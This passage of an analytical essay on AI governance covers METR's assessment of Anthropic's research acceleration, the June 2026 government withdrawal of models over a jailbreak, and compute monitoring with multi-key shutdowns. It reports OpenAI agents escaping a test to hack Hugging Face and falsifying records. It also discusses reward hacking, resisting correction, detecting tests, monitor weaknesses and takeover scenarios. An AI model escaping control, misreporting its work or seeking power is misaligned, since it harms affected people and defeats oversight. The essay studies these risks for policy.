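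None of the three state laws gives a state a way to supervise what the federal government does with AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, based in Berkeley, evaluates frontier models and the risks they pose. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

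METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic set the limits on that access. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

On 5 November METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

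Part of the evidence was Anthropic's scores on an index that combines the results of many tests. The scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the chips to run them, and none of the experiments may work.

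METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that implies progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. They were also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an inspector who only counted Anthropic's chips would have missed it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

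### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a serious reason, since a published guide to faster AI research might make the race more dangerous. But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous. METR did have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, which let readers know how much they had to take on trust.

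Anthropic also withdrew a planned check while METR was still working on it. METR was to examine how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. The check was voluntary, so Anthropic could end it. Lifland proposes regular audits of how companies allocate their compute, which would make this kind of check routine.

The investigation still revealed something that Anthropic's publications had not. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but judged that those models might already have crossed its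 early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR also depends on the companies it examines. It has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. When METR (2026) assessed another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's work can still produce findings that are unwelcome to the companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents.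 OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting the working system, but METR has not verified this.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full assessment without redactions. The head of the company's British and Irish business refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

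Byrne has the better argument. The danger of helping other developers is a reason not to publish the evidence, but showing it to a committee in private would help them only if the evidence leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic, so that elected representatives, not the company, would decide what they need to see.

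### Eighteen days in June

The US government has much stronger powers than METR, and it used them in early June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Transformer reports that the president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director revived the order after Trump withdrew it at the last minute, and that his adviser David Sacks had tried to stop it.

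On 12 June the Commerce Department turned to a rarely used power under export control law. Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) contains the fullest account, in a letter from five Democratic senators:

1. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included the company's own foreign employees in the United States.
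2. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone in the world.
3. On 26 June the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, after discussions with the administration.
4. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The models came back into use on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The administration had cited an undisclosed threat to national security. The senators write that officials later described the threat as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. The Washington Examiner instead linked the withdrawal to a hacking incident involving China.

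There is a good case for letting a government act this quickly. If a flaw let hackers use a frontier model for attacks, a hearing that took months would come too late. The senators say that the government can't be passive, because in July OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked another company unprompted. They also accept that the administration may have been responding to real dangers in June. The administration lifted the controls within three weeks, which suggests that it didn't want permanent control of the models.

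The senators object mainly to the process. They asked which officials decide that a model is too dangerous, what standards and legal powers those officials use, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also fear that customers who can't rely on American models will switch to Chinese ones. The share price of one Chinese developer roughly doubled after the withdrawal, according to their letter. It is hard to know how much of that gain would have lasted if the models had stayed offline.

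### Is it a licence?

The June order disclaims any requirement that companies get permission before they act, but Lawfare argues that the government now has such a licensing system in practice. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned when Trump signed the order that it created the infrastructure for licensing. He also called it "egregious" that the administration was classifying the details. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework in early November.

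Legally, a developer may release a model without asking anyone. But since 12 June every developer has known that the government can shut down a model within hours, so a government request for early access is difficult to refuse. The government therefore has much of the power of a licensing authority, but companies lack the protections a licensing law would normally give them, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. OpenAI has proposed a middle option, with compulsory government tests of the most capable models but no government power to block a release.

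The order also leaves out much of the danger that worries Davidson and colleagues, because someone who planned to misuse a model inside a company would not need to release it. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, pointed out that Anthropic's staff had been using an earlier Mythos model for about a month before the government knew of it.

The government isn't a neutral supervisor either. Transformer cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive hacking, and that senior officials had discussed taking shares in the major AI companies. A government that profits from a company and depends on its models has reasons to overlook those models' faults, and more ways to control the company.

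### When a safety system becomes a weapon

In June the government could stop two models without any special control over chips, because a single company ran them. A full monitoring system would extend this power over everyone who uses a lot of compute. It would include a register of chips, records of who rents them and a way to shut down forbidden work. Whoever ran the system could also use it to see what each university was working on, or to deny computing power to a newspaper or an opposition party.

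Something similar happened with SWIFT, a Belgian-based network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under European sanctions, and in 2022 it cut off several Russian ones. Many people would defend each of these decisions, but banks had joined SWIFT to send messages, and governments found they could also use it to watch those banks and exclude them.

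How much monitoring intrudes on ordinary people depends on its design. If inspectors randomly checked 10,000 of 17 billion requests a day, as in Cankaya's example, someone who sends ten requests a day would have about a 0.2% chance per year of having any of them checked. But if officials could choose the requests, they could examine everything one person had written. Both sides therefore need proof that the choice is random.

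The danger of exclusion is harder to prevent by design. Inspectors could most easily monitor a few large sites run by a few companies, but concentrating compute this way would also make it easier for a small group to control all of it. A treaty that banned large training runs but let governments exempt themselves would be especially risky, because it could give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear and make it illegal for anyone else to catch up.

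### Would any safeguard bind a determined government?

Legislators could divide the authority, so that one body keeps the register of chips and another decides on shutdowns. In June the Commerce Department issued its order without needing approval from a court or Congress. Dividing the work between two federal agencies might prevent mistakes, but it would do little to stop a president who could dismiss the heads of both. Giving part of the authority to the states or to Congress would help more, because they have their own voters and their own reasons to resist. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would instead reduce the states' authority by blocking their laws on model development for three years.

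Narrow disclosure limits what officials can learn. Data protected only by law loses that protection if the law changes. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army plan their internment, and Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records the same year. A system that never collects the data is safer, because it leaves no records for a later government to seize. That government could still order companies to start collecting the data, but more people would have to know and cooperate than if the records already existed.

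Courts have sometimes stopped a determined president. Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952, during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills the same day. But courts depend on someone bringing a case and on officials obeying the judgment. From 2006 a secret American court repeatedly approved the collection of records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and no open appeals court found the programme unlawful until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it. American export control law also exempts most decisions like the order of 12 June from the usual judicial review of government agencies, which would make it harder for a company to challenge one. A court would probably not have reached a final judgment within the 18 days.

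Engineers could also build the limits into the equipment, so that it accepts an order only if several keyholders approve it with their own digital keys. Suppose there are five keyholders. Each has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure to approve an abuse, and a 90% chance of approving a justified shutdown in time. If they act independently, the number of keys required makes a large difference:

| Keys required | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified shutdown fails |
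|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | under 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Three keys look like a reasonable compromise in this example. But five keyholders who live in one country are not independent if its government can threaten all of them. Some keyholders would have to live abroad, and few governments would let foreigners block an urgent shutdown at home.

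A government that controls the data center can also remove the locks on its chips. It would have to modify or replace the equipment on perhaps a hundred thousand chips, which would take time and many technicians. The other keyholders would probably notice, and the technicians could refuse, unless AI systems had already replaced them.

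## Is any of this enough if the AI itself cannot be controlled?

Inspectors, courts and keyholders can restrain people, but they would do little to restrain a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race could produce one, and if the AI itself won, it would not matter which country had built it. They call this the third risk of a race, after being overtaken and going to war.

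Their reasoning starts with training. Developers reward a system when it appears to do what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach if the system is switched off. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction, even if it had no feelings about people. It could copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators to leave it on.

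People and AI might face a security dilemma of their own. People might want to shut a system down because they feared it would soon be too strong, and the system might act first because it expected this, although both would have preferred to cooperate.

Racing makes all this more likely, because it takes time and money away from safety research and favours careless developers. A 2020 study that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AGI, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

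In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But an AI that seeks power may not get it, so this figure doesn't estimate the chance of disaster.

The third risk is a strong objection to the idea that a balance of power would make AI safe, but a weaker one to governance in general, because a developer can't slow a race between countries by doing better alignment research.

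### When the AI does obey

Solving alignment would not settle whose orders the AI follows. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that alignment could also make misuse easier, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with an AI that ignores instructions.

Many models learn to refuse dangerous requests because developers train them towards the answers that human raters prefer. With different ratings, the same method can teach a model to help with those requests. Researchers also want AI to accept correction so that developers can fix its mistakes, but a thief or dictator who got hold of such a system could also change its behaviour to serve their own purposes.

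Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off can be avoided. An AI that gave weight to everyone's interests would have no reason to help one group dominate another. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, could also reduce misuse without making the model more obedient. But companies earn more from AI that does what customers ask, and governments will want AI that serves their own country.

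Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes how obedient AI could still end in catastrophe:

1. The first AGIs follow their owners' orders, because this is easier to build than AI with good values of its own, and because the owners like power.
2. The owners don't stop others from building AGI. That would take sabotage and worldwide surveillance, and might start a nuclear war.
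3. More and more people get an AGI that can improve itself.
4. Eventually one of them orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks that whoever does this first probably wins.

The risk depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of giving such an order. Five owners would have about a 90% chance of getting through twenty years without any of them giving one, while a hundred would have about a 14% chance. Controls on chips could keep the number of owners small for a time.

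One reader noted a tension between the argument's second and fourth steps. If the first attack wins, stopping everyone else can't be so difficult, and the first owner could do it. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be very difficult, and that people might put it off until it had become bloodier. Another reader doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biology. A third expected every owner to get superhuman advice, including a warning that a fight for total control would probably end in disaster.

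After this discussion, Herd thought people could survive a handful of AGIs under different governments, but not indefinitely. Although the essay assumes that researchers can solve alignment, Herd still asked for an international agreement. Herd hoped that the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AI would see the danger, agree to a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits.

### Four combinations

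Alignment and governance can each go well or badly:

| Alignment | Governance | Main danger | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | People gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back | Keeping people able to do without AI |
| Good | Poor | Someone uses obedient AI to seize power, start a war or kill on a huge scale | Limits on who commands AI, and models that refuse to help |
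| Poor | Good | AI escapes control despite sensible precautions | The ability to stop early, and better alignment research |
| Poor | Poor | Hurried developers lose control and nobody can stop them | Slowing the race |

Even the first combination carries a risk. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a company that insists on human managers could lose business to one that lets AI decide, and how an army could fall behind in the same way. Each step would look sensible, but after enough of them, switching the AI off would shut down systems that people depend on, and few people would remember how to run things without it. Those governing AI would have to notice this dependence while it was still easy to reverse.

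Herd's essay concerns the second combination, as do Davidson and colleagues' worries about coups. Better alignment alone would not help much here, and might make things worse.

In the third, governance has to work early. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that once a sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals is out of control, laws and institutions will by definition be unable to restrain it. Whether people can misuse AI depends much more on society, because a criminal still needs access, money and other equipment, and the police can watch for all three. If AI took over slowly, through many small disruptions or concessions, governments would have more opportunities to intervene.

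The fourth combination has the dangers of both the second and the third, because a system can obey well enough to help someone commit one terrible act and still escape control later.

Some measures help in several of these cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for "uniform improvements", which reduce the risk of either takeover or misuse without raising the other. Their candidates include slowing the race, giving outsiders full access to assess a system before its release, making developers liable for harm, and requiring cloud companies to know their customers. They argue for these measures mostly on the grounds that they see no clear way for any of them to backfire.

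Some ways of slowing the race could also make a coup easier, such as a government taking over all large data centres. Independent assessment and customer checks carry less of this risk.

Other measures involve a trade-off. Publishing model weights lets researchers with less money study safety and keeps a few companies from holding all the power, but it also gives criminals a copy. Funding more alignment research reduces the risk of AI takeover, but some of the methods this research produces will also make AI easier to misuse.

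### Control as a continuing job

Hendrycks and colleagues take a position between those who look to engineers to control AI and those who look to governments. They distinguish tame problems, which have clear limits and a clear test of success, from wicked problems, which keep changing and whose solutions can create new difficulties. In their view, training today's models to follow instructions is a tame problem, while steering a large population of AI systems that keep designing their own successors is a wicked one. They compare the latter to running a big institution, which can drift from its purpose, so someone has to keep watching and correcting it.

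If they are right, no laboratory will reach a point where it has solved alignment and can safely go as fast as it likes. Developers also can't rehearse the later stages of automated AI research many times, because a single failure might be permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a full-speed attempt with the safeguards that existed in 2025 would probably end in a loss of control.

Competition affects how much of this risk a government will accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and losing control at −1,000. If it goes ahead, and either loses control with probability p or wins, the expected value is 100 − 1,100p.

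1. With no rival in sight, the government values waiting at 90, because it can build the same AI later. It should go ahead only if p is below about 1%.
2. If waiting means that a rival will dominate it, which it values at −100, it should accept any risk up to 18%.
3. If the rival is itself taking an 18% risk, waiting is worth only −262, because the rival's disaster would strike both countries. The government should now accept up to 33%.

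The rival can reason the same way about that 33%, so the acceptable risk keeps rising. Inspections and deterrence can reverse the process. If each government can see that the other is waiting, and expects to be able to stop the other if it starts again, the acceptable risk falls back towards 1%. Inspections could therefore make developers more careful even if they revealed nothing about an AI's goals.

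### What a delay can buy

Monitoring and deterrence mainly give alignment researchers time and governments a way to halt AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff to postpone superintelligence and prevent many of the ways people might lose control of it. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the alignment problem should want an off switch, because the power to halt dangerous AI work would also help against terrorists and sudden shifts in military power.

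Monitoring and deterrence both have to work before an AI escapes. Threats deter governments that fear losing a project, but an AI that had copied itself to computers around the world might have little to lose from an attack on the building where it started.

Time also helps only if researchers can use it. One argument for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, is that alignment research needs the most capable models. Leike hopes to hand the hardest part of the problem to a trustworthy model, which someone would first have to build.

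Suppose that making superintelligence safe needs six years of work, and that dangerous AI is three years away. If researchers could do all the work on existing models, a three-year pause would give them enough time. But if four of those six years of work require better models than exist today, researchers would run out of useful work after two years of the pause. They would have three more years once development resumed, and would finish one year short. A longer pause would not help, but slowing development to half speed would, because it would stretch the three years to six and keep providing better models to study.

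A slowdown therefore looks better for alignment than a complete stop, as long as the models that researchers need are not too dangerous to build. But a slowdown is harder to verify, because inspectors can't just check that the power is off.

Governments would also need a way to tell when it was safe to continue. Nobody can measure whether an AI has the right goals the way an inspector can weigh uranium. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a misaligned model will pass. If each misaligned version of a model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test, and a developer tries ten different ones, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is "not a complete strategy", and list this as one of its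 drawbacks.

### What compute monitoring would have shown in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models left an isolated test environment without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 AI agents took part, though each should have been working separately.

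Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. A register of chips would not have revealed it sooner, because OpenAI's own models were running in a test that OpenAI had started. Nothing about the number or location of the chips would have looked wrong.

Recomputation would probably have missed it too. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. At the site in Cankaya's example, inspectors repeat one request in 1.7 million. If each message or file had been a single request, they would have had about a 4% chance of sampling any of them. The true chance of sampling the agents' activity would have been higher, because they did much more than send messages. But recomputation checks only whether the declared model produced the recorded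 output, and it had. To notice anything wrong, the inspectors would have needed to examine what the model was doing. A complete record of the traffic leaving the building would at least have helped investigators afterwards.

Monitoring the models' reasoning would have been far more useful. The models write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI already used software to scan this text in many other projects, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate after studying the incident closely. One of its teams had seen early signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious those signs were. Better detection would have helped only if the warning had reached somebody with the authority to stop the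 tests.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models, read complete records of what they did and interview staff. Even with good access, METR's team found the behaviour difficult to understand. It spent six days at OpenAI and had so much text to read that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It also found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. An inspector who relied on an AI's own account of its work could therefore be misled.

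The public learned of the incident because both companies chose to disclose it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that no current policy on frontier AI would have required the companies to tell even a government. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, likewise call for better rules on sharing information, since the incident began in a company's internal testing. A reporting rule would impose little burden and would help with both misuse and loss of control.

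Compute monitoring could have helped with the response. In late August OpenAI was still keeping its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it worked on safeguards, but outsiders had to take its word for this. Auditors with access to its chip logs could have checked, and rivals might have been more willing to slow down if they had known that the run was really on hold.

### If loss of control is unlikely

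Not everyone saw the incident as evidence that AI is getting out of hand. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the real lesson is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. OpenAI's findings partly support a less dramatic reading. The company had tested the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this kind of test. The agents were also trying to get a good score, and there is no sign that they sought power for its own sake.

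Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the incident the first publicly known attack that AI agents designed and carried out by themselves, and says few people are ready to face the implications. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, describes it as a major warning shot that might be the last. The two readings are compatible. Ordinary carelessness let the models out, and they were capable enough to do serious harm. A race would make such carelessness more common.

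Some sceptics have more general reasons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two. A moderate amount of power might be enough for most goals, so an AI would gain little from taking over the world. An AI might also act on a loose collection of habits rather than relentlessly pursue a single goal. They reply that an AI that can plan would still see the advantages of power, and could seek it alongside more direct ways of reaching its goal. But they accept that systems with limited goals, such as finishing one task by tonight, may be less dangerous.

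*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* responds to a book arguing that most goals an AI might end up with are incompatible with human survival. The essay argues that there is some truth in this but that the book's case is much too confident. Developers might first build an AI as trustworthy as the best people alive, then have it solve the remaining problems. This is close to Leike's plan, and it only works if there is enough time to check that the first AI is trustworthy.

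Narayanan and Kapoor go further, writing in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people can and should stay in control of AI, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. According to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it, and expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI.

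These doubts have different consequences for policy. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive and obey its owners should worry less about losing control of it and more about who owns it. The case for a decades-long halt would be much weaker, but the case for limiting governments and companies would be just as strong. Deterrence would also keep part of its purpose, protecting against domination by a rival.

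Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view would reject more of the programme. If no AI can bring decisive power, governments have little reason to threaten each other's data centres, and worldwide chip monitoring would mostly create new opportunities for surveillance. Such a sceptic could still support incident reports, outside testing and better security for hospitals and power grids. These measures would also help if the sceptics were wrong, though they would be far from enough to stop a superintelligence.
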